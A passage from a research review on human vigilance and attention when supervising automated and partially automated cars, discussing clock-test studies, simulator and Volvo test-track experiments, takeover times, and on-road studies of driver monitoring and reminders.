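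Warm and colleagues also relied on measurements of blood flow to the brain. The flow declined along with performance in people who were looking for signals, but not in people who looked at the same display without a task. If monotony alone were responsible, blood flow should have declined in both groups.

Other physical measurements point towards underload. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding*, cite research by Pattyn and colleagues (2008) in which heart rate and breathing slowed as performance got worse. The effect of the telephone call in Mackworth's experiment is also hard to explain with the resource account, since a message is very unlikely to have refilled an exhausted supply in a few seconds. A defender of that account could reply that people can briefly draw on a reserve when something rouses them.

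Adding a second task should distinguish the overload account from the boredom account, because it ought to harm someone who is overloaded and help someone who is bored. Experiments have found both effects. When Helton and Russell gave people extra material to remember while they looked for an occasional letter O among Ds, their performance declined more steeply. Pop and colleagues (2012) asked people monitoring an air traffic display to click on each aircraft as it arrived, and the decline disappeared. In simulated driving, Mishler and Chen found that occasional general-knowledge questions helped people detect hazards, while questions about the road did not.

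The harmful tasks tend to be continuous and to use the memory or eyesight needed for watching, whereas the helpful ones are mostly brief and occasional. Mishler and Chen conclude that depletion and disengagement both contribute, which seems right. A short conversation may therefore help a bored supervisor, but not every activity in the cab is better than none. Rest breaks are a safer remedy because they should help whether the cause is depletion or disengagement.

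### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In Mackworth's clock test, only the observer looks for signals. An automated machine detects most problems by itself, which gives the person monitoring it a further reason to stop checking.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) studied automation complacency with a computer task that imitated some of the work in a cockpit. Participants steered a cursor and managed fuel levels by hand while an automated system monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to correct any malfunction the automation missed. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

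When the automation's reliability was constant, participants caught only about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 80 per cent when its reliability varied. In a second experiment, participants did not also have to attend to a cursor or fuel, and they caught nearly all of the missed malfunctions. The complacency seems to have come from how people divided their attention between competing tasks.

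The experiment probably understates how much people can come to trust a machine. Even the more reliable automation missed one malfunction in eight, or about one every five minutes, and participants used it for a few hours at most. A driver may supervise a car for months without seeing a dangerous error. But the second experiment suggests that a test driver with no other duties would do better than one who also has to type notes.

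People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images, similar to luggage X-rays, for tools. The searchers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the proportion of signals from 2 to 36 per cent. Observers made fewer hits and fewer false alarms when signals were rarer, which means that much of the effect comes from greater caution about reporting a signal.

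The National Academies describe several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later performed better than people who trained with rare ones, regardless of how often signals appeared in the test. A company could apply this by training test drivers with many staged failures on a closed track. It is unknown how long the benefit would last during months of uneventful driving.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that engineers who automate a process often leave the operator to monitor it and take over if it goes wrong. The operator's manual skills then fade from lack of use, although a failure may require unusually skilful control. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that people also can't monitor well. She called it "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to keep watching effectively where very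 little happens, in a passage that Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016) quote in *From Mackworth’s clock to the open road*.

Mackworth's observers still caught about 72 per cent of signals in their last half-hour, so "impossible" is too strong a word for sustained monitoring. A supervisor who caught 72 per cent of a prototype's dangerous errors would be well worth having. Bainbridge's point about skills is harder to dismiss, because a supervisor who notices every failure may still handle it badly. Clock tests can't measure how well people handle failures, because observers only have to report the signals they see.

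### Why a better machine leaves its monitor less to contribute

Suppose a machine makes one dangerous error every 100 hours, and the person monitoring it catches 90 per cent of these errors. In a million hours, the machine makes 10,000 errors, of which the monitor catches 9,000 and misses 1,000. Engineers then improve the machine until it makes one error every 10,000 hours. The monitor now has so little to do that they catch only 50 per cent. In a million hours, the machine makes 100 errors, of which the monitor catches 50 and misses 50. These figures are invented, as are those in the middle row of the table.

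| Machine | Errors per million hours | Share caught | Errors prevented | Errors uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error per 100 hours | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| One error per 200 hours | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| One error per 10,000 hours | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |

The best machine has one-twentieth as many uncaught errors as the first, even though its monitor is much less attentive, so a falling catch rate is not a reason to keep a machine unreliable. But the monitor prevents 50 errors with the best machine, compared with 9,000 with the first. That is one error prevented for every 20,000 hours of watching, or about ten years of full-time work, compared with one for every 111 hours.

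In the middle row, the machine makes half as many errors as before, but uncaught errors rise from 1,000 to 2,500 because its monitor has relaxed and now misses 50 per cent of errors instead of 10 per cent. Uncaught errors increase whenever the share that the monitor misses grows by a larger factor than the number of errors falls. The danger is greatest when a machine has become good enough to trust but still fails fairly often.

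Removing the monitor from the best machine would double its uncaught errors, from 50 to 100. Whether catching 50 errors justifies a million hours of someone's time depends on how serious the errors are and on the harm monitors do. If a monitor intervened needlessly once every 1,000 hours, those million hours would include 1,000 needless interventions and 50 useful ones. Most of the needless ones would be harmless, but sudden braking on a busy road can cause a crash.

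### Do the results transfer to driving?

Wartime radar operators prompted Mackworth's research, so the decrement is not merely a product of bored volunteers. But a radar screen is much more like Mackworth's clock than a road is. Cabrall and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands tried to measure the difference. They compiled 18 features of the classic vigilance situation from the most-cited research of each decade since the 1940s. Among other things, the person works alone at a long, monotonous task, and the signals are rare, brief, unpredictable and mixed with many similar non-signals.

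They then examined 69 tasks from 39 publications about vigilance in driving. In 39 of these, people responded to something on the road by driving, for example by steering back to the centre of the lane. In the other 30, people did something that isn't part of driving, such as pressing a button when they heard a tone. The driving tasks shared 36 per cent of the classic features on average, compared with 64 per cent for the others. No driving task shared more than 12 of the 18 features.

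For 46 per cent of the features, it is unclear from the published descriptions of the driving tasks whether the feature was present, so the true overlap could be anywhere from 36 to 82 per cent. This makes the overlap weaker evidence against applying the clock results to driving than it first appears. Only 8 of the 39 driving task descriptions included a signal rate, although the rarity of signals is central to the idea of vigilance.

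The Delft comparison also provides little evidence about supervising automation, because most of the tasks involved driving by hand. Steering keeps drivers occupied and gives them feedback within seconds if they stop paying attention. A supervising driver loses much of that feedback, so their situation is probably closer to the clock test than the comparison's average suggests.

Cabrall and colleagues separately examined an experiment in which a car signalled its driver to take over. The experiment had half of the classic features, and they thought that take-over requests in general might have about 83 per cent of them. That figure is partly conjecture and gives every feature equal weight. A take-over request is usually a loud alarm, whereas the decrement is best known from signals that are easy to miss. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when a signal stays until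 someone notices it. An alarm that keeps sounding should therefore work much better than the double step of a clock hand, even after a long drive.

The same reasoning applies to some hazards that a supervising driver must find unaided. A stationary lorry remains visible and grows larger as the car approaches. A driver may see it late but is unlikely to miss it altogether, so response time matters more than the hit rate. A child who steps out between parked cars is much more like Mackworth's brief signal.

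Practice may also protect some kinds of detection. The National Academies describe an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981) in which people practised a detection task several hundred times until it became automatic, and then kept up their performance throughout the watch. Experienced drivers have had that much practice at noticing brake lights, but almost none at noticing that software has failed to recognise a ladder.

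The hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory is the rarity of real failures. In the online version of the clock test on the website PsyToolkit, about 10 per cent of the movements are signals, compared with just over half a per cent in the original. Even the original had a signal every two or three minutes. With a machine that fails once every 10,000 hours, a researcher would need about 5,000 two-hour sessions to observe one failure. Experimenters therefore have to make failures far more common than they are on the road, which probably makes participants more alert than a real supervisor would be.

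## Driving-simulator and test-track experiments

In a driving simulator, researchers can make a car's automation miss a hazard every minute without anyone getting hurt. On a closed test track, they can do the same with a real car and a soft obstacle. The best-known experiments of both kinds last less than an hour, so they mainly show how attention changes within a single drive.

### Detecting hazards for 40 minutes

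Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decline in detection that Mackworth found with his clock test also occurs in an automated car. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself past vehicles waiting at junctions. Some of these vehicles had stopped in a dangerous position that the automation couldn't detect, and the participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

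Participants detected 30 per cent fewer dangerous vehicles at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and afterwards described the task as difficult and stressful. Their false alarms stayed steady, which suggests that they had become worse at telling safe vehicles from dangerous ones, not just more reluctant to report a danger.

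The same three psychologists published a follow-up in 2019 with 60 drivers, whose average age was about 20. The simulated car travelled at 60 mph (97 km/h) through fog on a straight rural road. Half the drivers passed a stopped vehicle every two seconds and the other half passed one every four seconds. Each vehicle appeared 53 metres ahead, about two seconds away, and vanished after a third of a second. About one in 19 was dangerous, meaning that it stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. The vehicles alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

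Drivers detected more of the dangerous vehicles when they had fewer vehicles to inspect and when they knew which side to look at. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then levelled off, much as it had in Mackworth's clock test. From the first ten minutes to the last, it fell by 6 per cent in the easiest version and 20 per cent in the hardest. Rice University, where DeLucia works, gives the range as 7 to 21 per cent, and adds that the success rate was at best close to 88 per cent even in the first ten minutes.

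The practice drive may have exaggerated this decline. One vehicle in ten was dangerous during practice, so drivers may have begun the main drive expecting too many dangerous vehicles and then adjusted. False alarms fell along with correct detections, which is consistent with this. But sensitivity also fell, which a change in expectations wouldn't explain.

The psychologists concluded that the drivers were overloaded, because they did worse when the task was harder. An overload theory also predicts that performance should decline faster over time in the harder versions, but the decline was not significantly steeper. The experiment supports overload as the explanation for this task. However, judging up to 30 parked vehicles a minute in fog is much busier than watching a car drive itself along an empty motorway, where an owner may be bored instead.

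Drivers rated the workload of all four versions similarly, even though their performance differed between versions. If people can't tell when monitoring has become too hard, it would be unwise to rely on them to decide when they need a break.

Mishler and Chen found a much smaller decline. Their 117 participants watched a 45-minute video of an automated drive and had five seconds to press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Detection fell from 98.7 per cent in the first quarter of the hazards to 93.8 per cent in the last, and the average response slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds. At 100 km/h, the delay adds about 2.4 metres to the distance travelled before the driver reacts. The nearly fivefold rise in misses, from 1.3 to 6.2 per cent, is more worrying.

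The two tasks differ in several ways, but an important difference is probably how long people have to see the hazard. Detection of brief or ambiguous hazards could plausibly fall by 30 per cent, but that figure is a poor estimate for hazards that stay in view.

### An obstacle on a Volvo test track

Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would take over from the automation in a real car. They recruited 106 Volvo employees, excluding test drivers and anyone who worked on automated driving. Each participant sat in a Volvo that followed another car around a Swedish test track at about 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to avoid an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to act. The obstacle had been briefly visible across a bend 14 seconds before their car reached it.

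The researchers told 30 of the participants to supervise the car but also said it could drive itself for the whole trip. The car did not warn them if they looked away. Eleven looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one person had started to steer before the car braked by itself. Because the instructions encouraged people to trust the car, the results are a poor guide to what drivers do when they know its limits.

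For the other 76 participants, the car warned them when they looked away for too long but did not brake for the obstacle. Sixteen of them read a short manual that stressed their responsibility to intervene. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

The remaining 60 were told explicitly, during half an hour of training that included videos, that the car didn't detect objects on the road. Sixteen of them still crashed. In total, 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle.

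Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had no such rule. In a later paper from the same project, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) concluded that requiring hands on the wheel did not change how drivers responded. The groups are too small to show that the rule makes no difference, as the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 16 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to 29 more. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the rule had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand, so holding it does not guarantee that a driver will avoid a crash.

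Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some of those who crashed may have been explaining to themselves why they hadn't acted.

The setting may also have made people more willing to wait. A backup safety driver was on board, the obstacles were soft, and some participants said hitting one probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. No group met the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiments can't show how many of the crashes the automation caused. There was also no group that met it after five minutes instead of 30, which would have helped separate the effects of time and trust.

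### Why looking at the road isn't enough

To avoid an obstacle, a supervising driver has to look towards it, recognise it, judge that the car won't deal with it, and then steer or brake. A gaze-tracking camera measures only the first step. Drivers in the Volvo experiments often failed at the third step, the judgement. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

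Drivers hardly ever have to make this judgement in ordinary driving. Someone steering by hand who sees a rubbish bag knows the car won't avoid it unless they act. A supervising driver has reason to wait, because the car has been braking correctly behind the vehicle in front for half an hour. Waiting seems more sensible the better the car usually drives. But if the driver has three seconds and needs one to steer clear, waiting two seconds to see whether the car will react uses up the whole margin.

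Victor and colleagues summarised their results by saying that 28 per cent of drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, which understates how much looking away mattered. Among the 60 trained drivers, six of the nine who glanced away from the road during the last five seconds crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who kept watching. Keeping one's eyes on the road seems to have helped a great deal, but about 20 per cent of the drivers who did so still crashed.

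Gaze warnings are worth having, because none of the 16 drivers who received both the manual and the warnings looked away for more than eight seconds. But a driver whom a monitoring system classes as attentive may still not expect to act. Victor and colleagues recommended that the automation either not depend on the driver at all or share control with the driver throughout, so that it is clear who is in charge.

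### How quickly a fallback user responds

An alarm sounds when the car needs help, so a fallback user doesn't have to detect the problem. Experiments on this role usually measure takeover time, which runs from this request until the person grabs the wheel or presses the brake. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, the analysis showed that takeover time depends on factors including the urgency of the situation and the type of request. Several simulator studies found average takeover times of about one second in urgent situations.

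A short takeover time does not necessarily mean the handover was safe. People take over faster when a crash is closer, so a system that warns them very late could produce short takeover times. An average also gives little information about the slowest users, who are the most likely to crash.

Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016) found that drivers taking back control quickly got their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But if they had been busy with another task, they were worse at processing the traffic situation and keeping the car near the centre of its lane. Samuel and colleagues (2016) found that drivers were less likely to notice a hazard when warned four seconds before it appeared than when warned eight or twelve seconds before.

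Some takeovers are unnecessary. In a simulator experiment by Becker and colleagues (2022), drivers intervened in about 16 to 26 per cent of cases in which an automated car was already braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in. Even a quick intervention can cause a collision that the car would have avoided by itself.

### Seven seconds to understand the traffic

In a widely cited 2017 study from Delft, Lu, Coster and de Winter estimated how long a person needs to understand the traffic. They showed people animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat and lasting one to 20 seconds. After each clip, the viewers rebuilt the scene from above by placing cars around their own. Viewers needed about seven seconds to know how many cars there were and where, and up to 20 seconds to know which were faster or slower than their own car.

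At 130 km/h, a car travels about 250 metres in seven seconds. The ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows would be enough to locate the surrounding cars, but perhaps not to judge their speeds.

Those clips contained no hazards, so Lu and colleagues repeated the task in 2020 with 32 participants and added clips in which a car had stopped directly ahead. Participants also had to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. A hazard might sharpen attention by giving people a reason to study the scene, or narrow it by drawing their eyes to one object. For most clip lengths, the hazard made little difference to how well people rebuilt the scene. But after one-second clips, they remembered the surrounding traffic less well if there was a hazard, probably because the stationary car kept them from checking the rear-view mirror.

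A quick takeover can still go wrong. For example, a person who looks up, sees a stopped car and swerves within a second may not know that another car is alongside.

Even so, seven seconds isn't a minimum for safe driving. The Delft task measures how well people remember every nearby car, whereas a driver approaching a stopped vehicle may only need to know whether the next lane is free. In the 2020 experiment, how accurately people rebuilt the scene correlated only weakly to moderately with whether they made the right decision.

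Results from a real car are more encouraging. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving*, by Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, describes a test similar to Volvo's, in which a lead car swerved around a stationary object. This time, the car issued a take-over request either nine or 18 seconds before a possible collision, according to an overview by Pipkorn (2021). None of the drivers crashed after a request.

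Many supervising drivers had reacted late because they were unsure whether the car would handle the obstacle. The alarm probably helped by removing that doubt. A fallback user may therefore be safer than a supervising driver in the same situation, despite being allowed to look away, but only if the system detects that the user needs to take over.

Fallback users may also have trouble staying awake. Researchers recorded the brain activity of 23 adults in a prototype on a test track and found lower mental workload but more sleepiness during Level 3 driving than during Level 2. Because a Level 3 system permits people to relax, its alarm has to work on someone who is drowsy as well as on someone who is reading.

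### Questions, breaks and interruptions

The general-knowledge questions that helped Mishler and Chen's participants were very simple, such as whether January is the first month of the year. That group heard eight recorded questions during the 45-minute video. Another group answered eight questions about the road, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and a control group answered none.

The group with general-knowledge questions missed 2.0 per cent of the hazards, compared with 5.5 per cent for each of the other groups. Mishler and Chen suggest that any question can rouse a bored driver, but a question about a road sign also draws the eyes away from the traffic. Responses still slowed over time in all three groups.

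Earlier research on manual driving had similar results. Drory (1985) found that a brief voice task every 15 minutes improved performance in a long simulated truck drive, and other researchers had some success with quizzes and word association. However, Caird and colleagues (2018) found in a meta-analysis that phone use made drivers worse at detecting hazards and increased collisions, though a long call is very different from a few seconds of easy speech every five minutes.

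The benefit might not last. Eight questions in a single experiment are a novelty, but a test driver who heard one every five or six minutes would answer more than 80 in an eight-hour shift. After a month, the driver could be answering them without thinking. A company could test this cheaply by asking its own drivers the questions and measuring how quickly they respond to staged events on a closed track.

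Activities that help a fallback user could be dangerous for a supervising driver. Miller and colleagues (2015) found that people who read or watched videos were less likely to become drowsy than people who only supervised the car. But these participants had 20 seconds' notice before they had to drive. A driver who must react to an unannounced failure within two seconds can't rely on reading or videos to stay alert. For people who may look away, Köhn and colleagues (2019) found that temporarily interrupting their other activity led to faster takeovers and better self-reported awareness of the traffic. A car could pause a film every few minutes with little drawback beyond interrupting the viewer.

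Greenlee and colleagues suggested rest breaks in their 2019 paper, but neither of their experiments tested them. The best support for breaks is still Mackworth's clock test, but drivers can't practically leave a motorway every 30 minutes to rest. Steering by hand for a while might serve as a partial break by giving the driver something to do, but this is also untested. A driver who is already sleepy needs to stop.

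### Making the automation the backup

Another remedy is to have the person drive and the software act as backup, so that the person always has a reason to watch the road. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested a design in which a camera tracks the eyes of a person driving by hand. If the driver looks away for too long, the software steers and gradually slows the car until the driver looks back.

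The 91 participants, all students at Delft, took simulated drives of less than three minutes. Some supervised an automated car, some used the backup design, and some drove without automation. Throughout the drive, they also had to remember and enter numbers shown on a laptop beside the screen. After about a minute they came to a fallen tree across the road and had roughly five seconds to respond. After about two minutes they came to a stalled motorcycle and had roughly two seconds.

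Ten of 13 people did nothing about the tree when they supervised with their hands off the wheel, compared with two of 13 when they had to keep a hand on it. The Delft and Volvo participants had different problems, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The Delft participants were looking away from the road about three-quarters of the time, and some may have been unsure whether they were allowed to steer. A hand on the wheel could remind a distracted person that steering is their job. The Volvo drivers were mostly watching already but expected the car to act.

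Supervisors failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters with an obstacle, or 31 per cent. With the backup design, drivers failed to notice the obstacle or didn't try to avoid it in three of 102 encounters, or 3 per cent, but they still hit it 45 times, so the comparison makes the design look better than it was. The 12 people who drove without automation hit nothing.

Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to faults in the prototype. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the software. Because of a programming error, the system waited for four seconds of attention to the road before it returned control, instead of the intended two. Even two seconds would have taken up all the time the driver had to react to the motorcycle. Any such delay is a basic problem with the idea, because a distracted driver who looks up and sees danger needs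 the wheel immediately.

Some participants used a version of the software that took over only if the driver looked away and the car was about to leave its course or hit something. This version drove 17 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the version that relied on gaze alone. Participants liked it better when they could see whether the backup was on. The paper describes this version as no less safe, partly because its users spent no more time off the road. But they hit the obstacle in 33 of 50 encounters, compared with 12 of 52 for the gaze-only version. Faults in the prototype may have caused many of these collisions, so the experiment does not establish how safe either version is.

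People who stayed in charge of the driving, with automation as a backup, looked away 54 per cent of the time. This was about the same as people driving without automation and much less than people supervising the automation, who looked away 75 per cent of the time. The backup design deserves a longer trial with a system that hands back control properly.

### From short drives to working shifts

Most of these failures came far too often to be realistic. In the 2019 follow-up by Greenlee and colleagues, a dangerous vehicle appeared every 38 to 75 seconds on average, and in Mishler and Chen's video a car crossed the line about every 40 seconds. Even the Volvo drivers met their obstacle within half an hour. As with the clock tests, these experiments could therefore understate how much attention lapses in someone who hasn't seen a serious error for months.

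The absence of danger has the opposite effect, because a person who can't be injured may let a simulated car hit a virtual tree out of curiosity or confusion. Drivers have also responded to takeover requests faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. For these reasons, the 30 per cent decline in Greenlee's experiment and Volvo's 28 per cent crash rate help show that a problem exists and which remedies might be worth trying, but they can't be used to estimate what happens in traffic.

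The participants also differed from the people who supervise test vehicles under permit rules. Many were students, and the average age was 30 or younger in 46 per cent of the takeover experiments that reported ages. Volvo excluded professional test drivers. Training might make these drivers much better at judging when to intervene, although half an hour of training did not protect all of Volvo's employees.

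None of the supervised drives described here lasted longer than 45 minutes, whereas a test driver in an interstate truck may legally supervise for 11 hours. The levelling-off after the first 10 or 20 minutes is mildly reassuring, but another decline could follow once fatigue sets in. An experiment could measure this by staging one failure per shift on a closed track, in either the first hour or the seventh. If trained drivers caught 80 per cent of the early failures and 60 per cent of the late ones, researchers would need about 80 failures at each time to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means 160 eight-hour shifts, or 1,280 hours. A company that tests ordinary cars in California already needs roughly 2,000 hours of supervised city driving before it can remove the driver, so it could easily run a study of this size.

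## Studies of drivers and test drivers on public roads

Studies on public roads measure attention indirectly, by timing responses to a harmless signal, tracking drivers' eyes or filming what else they do, because researchers can't make a car swerve towards a lorry to see whether its driver notices. These measures are poorer than a count of missed hazards, but the traffic is real and some of the studies last for months.

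### Response times in four cars

*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of the Level 2 systems of a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue. People drove with the automation on and off while doing a simple detection task, and the researchers compared their response times over eight successive periods. Responses slowed over time, and they slowed more when the automation was on. A later meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), reports that the study had 71 drivers and that the average response time over the whole drive did not differ between the two modes.

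Strayer, Cooper and colleagues had almost certainly described these same drives three years earlier, in *Driver's Arousal and Workload Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020). Their report also has 71 drivers, 25 of them women, in the same four cars. The drivers drove on two interstate highways near Salt Lake City for about 20 minutes at a time, with ten-minute breaks. Every three to five seconds a small motor taped to the driver's arm vibrated, and the driver pressed a switch against the steering wheel.

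On average, drivers took 474 milliseconds to respond to a vibration when they drove by hand and 486 when the automation was on. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 30 centimetres in those 12 milliseconds. Drivers responded to 96 per cent of the vibrations in manual driving and 95 per cent with automation. Automation explained at most 2.7 per cent of the variation in any of the study's eight measures, which included heart rate and questionnaires. The study had 192 test sessions, enough to detect much smaller effects than that, so the average differences seem to have been tiny.

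Strayer and colleagues took slow responses to the vibration as a sign that drivers were giving slightly more attention to the road and had less left for the task. Biondi and colleagues, however, took the growing delay as a sign of declining vigilance. The task alone can't show which interpretation is right, because overloaded and drowsy drivers both respond late, as Strayer and colleagues acknowledge.

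The researchers recorded brain activity to test whether drivers were watching more closely with the automation on. One brain rhythm, called alpha, is strongest when the eyes are closed and weakens when a person looks hard at something. It was slightly weaker with the automation on, which favours the view that drivers were watching more closely. But the result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.049), and McDonnell and colleagues (2023) found no difference when they later analysed what appear to be the same 71 people.

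An average over the whole drive also does not show how attention changed during it. People new to the technology may have watched it warily at first and then tired of watching sooner than they would have tired of steering, which would be consistent with both papers.

Response times were longest in the Volvo, at 512 milliseconds, compared with 464 in the Cadillac. Biondi and colleagues attribute such differences to the design of the cars' interfaces. But in Strayer's analysis, the gap between the cars did not change significantly when the automation was on, so it is poor evidence that one Level 2 system keeps drivers more alert than another.

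Most participants had never used a Level 2 system before. A researcher sat beside them, and they could not use their phones or play music. The study is therefore a reasonable test of whether people *can* supervise a car for 20 minutes when someone is watching them and there is nothing else to do. They seem able to, with a small decline. Longer drives may be harder. In an hour-long simulator experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2021), which Vasta and Biondi summarise, drivers with automation responded more slowly than drivers without it, but only after 40 minutes.

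Vasta and Biondi combined 41 studies, 19 of them on real roads, with 1,482 participants in total. They found no significant difference in mental workload between manual driving and driving with a Level 2 system. However, with the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something unrelated to driving. Much of the problem on real roads may therefore be that drivers do other things because supervising leaves them free to.

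### Where drivers look and what they do after weeks of use

In a 2021 study, Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed Tesla owners in their own cars and examined 290 occasions when the driver switched Autopilot off. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reports that drivers spent 76 per cent of the time looking at the road when they drove by hand and 64 per cent when the automation was on. Time spent looking elsewhere rose by half, from 24 to 36 per cent.

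Comparing the moments before and after a switch keeps the driver, the car and the trip the same. But people often switch off the automation because they are approaching an exit or roadworks, which would draw their eyes to the road anyway. Some of the 12-point gap is therefore probably due to the road rather than Autopilot.

A simulator experiment by Eddine and colleagues suggests that drivers who look away from the road take in what they see. The 27 participants looked at more roadside billboards when the automation was on, and recognised more of them in a surprise test afterwards. A driver reading a billboard may still see brake lights ahead, but has less attention for a small steering error.

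In almost every study of ordinary use, drivers decide when to switch the system on. If they use it mainly on quiet roads, they will look away more and appear more tired with it on, even if it has no effect on them. Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this bias in a study of 30 commuters who drove Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. On some trips the commuters chose when to use the automation, and on others the researchers told them whether to use it. According to Vasta and Biondi, on the assigned trips drivers showed no difference in signs of fatigue, or in how often they handled phones and other objects, with the automation on or off. This is good evidence that some of the effect in other field studies comes from the choice of road.

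It doesn't explain changes over time in the same people, which several studies have found. Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, worked with MIT on a four-week trial published in 2021. Ten of their volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. The institute reported that they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. It counted taking both hands off the wheel as one such sign.

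Vasta and Biondi counted only activities unrelated to driving, and found that the same ten drivers did no more of them overall with the automation on than off. But in the later part of the study, though not the earlier part, the drivers handled their phones more with the automation on. The size of the change depends heavily on what one counts, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Still, both measures changed as one would expect if drivers were becoming complacent.

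Dunn and colleagues (2021) compared 30 people who owned cars with driver assistance with 120 people who borrowed such cars. The owners spent more time looking away from the road when a Level 2 system was on than when it was off, and were more likely to do things that needed their eyes or hands. The borrowers showed no difference on either measure. Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers pass from a novelty phase, in which they experiment with the system and watch it closely, to an experienced phase, in which they rely on it too much.

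That explanation is plausible, but the owners and borrowers were different people. Owners had chosen to pay for the technology and may have trusted it from the start, while borrowers knew they had to return the car to the researchers in a few weeks. Following the same people from their first day to their second year would be a better test.

Noble and colleagues (2021) recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road more often and for more time in total. Their longest glance away was longer, but their average glance was no longer than with the automation off. They were also more likely to browse on a phone. Warnings triggered by one long glance address only part of this pattern, because many short glances can add up to a lot of time not watching the road.

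The results from the 20-minute drives near Salt Lake City are therefore compatible with those from months of ordinary use. New users under observation watch the road about as well as they do when driving by hand, but at least some of them watch it less after some weeks alone in the car.

### Whether reminders restore attention

A study the IIHS published in 2024 tested whether driver monitoring counteracts any tendency for drivers to watch less as they grow used to partial automation. Fourteen people who had not used such a system before drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

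Drivers usually responded to the reminders within about three seconds, before the warnings became more insistent. The number of warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent over the month. A manufacturer that looked only at its warning logs could conclude that its customers had become more attentive.

As the weeks went on, drivers learned what the car required of them and when, and they responded accordingly. Video recordings showed that in the seconds before, during and after a reminder, they spent more time looking away from the road, doing something else, or with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder ended.

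Reminders therefore seem to improve supervision somewhat, but they improve the behaviour that the car measures much more. They do end individual lapses, and a driver who looks up every few minutes will notice more than one who never looks up. But drivers may even start to treat the reminder as the signal to pay attention, as a fallback user treats a request to take over. That would be dangerous with a Level 2 system, because the reminder responds to what the driver is doing and not to what is on the road.

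The experiment had no group without reminders, so it can't show how inattentive the drivers would have become without them. They might have paid much less attention. This version of Autopilot estimated attention from the force on the steering wheel, and about half of the reminders came when the driver already had at least one hand on it. People may take reminders less seriously if they think half of them are wrong.

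A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should make fewer such mistakes, and it measures something closer to attention. But the Volvo test-track experiments showed that some people watch an obstacle and still wait for the car to act. A fair test of a monitoring system would use an outcome that its own sensors don't measure. Researchers could lend people cars with different kinds of reminders for three months, then bring them to a closed track and measure how quickly they respond when the car fails to brake.

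### Sleepiness and long shifts

The volunteers in these studies mostly drove for an hour or two at a time. Among the on-road studies that Vasta and Biondi list, the longest single session for which they give a duration lasted three hours and had 16 participants (Stapel and colleagues, 2019). These participants responded more slowly to a detection task when the automation was on.

In *Effects of partially automated driving on the development of driver sleepiness*, Swedish researchers had 89 people drive on a motorway, by hand or with a Level 2 system, either in the daytime after a full night's sleep or at night when they were short of sleep. Driving at night made people much sleepier, by their own ratings and by physical measures such as how long their eyes closed when they blinked. Automation made them only slightly sleepier, and had little or no effect on people who were alert in the daytime.

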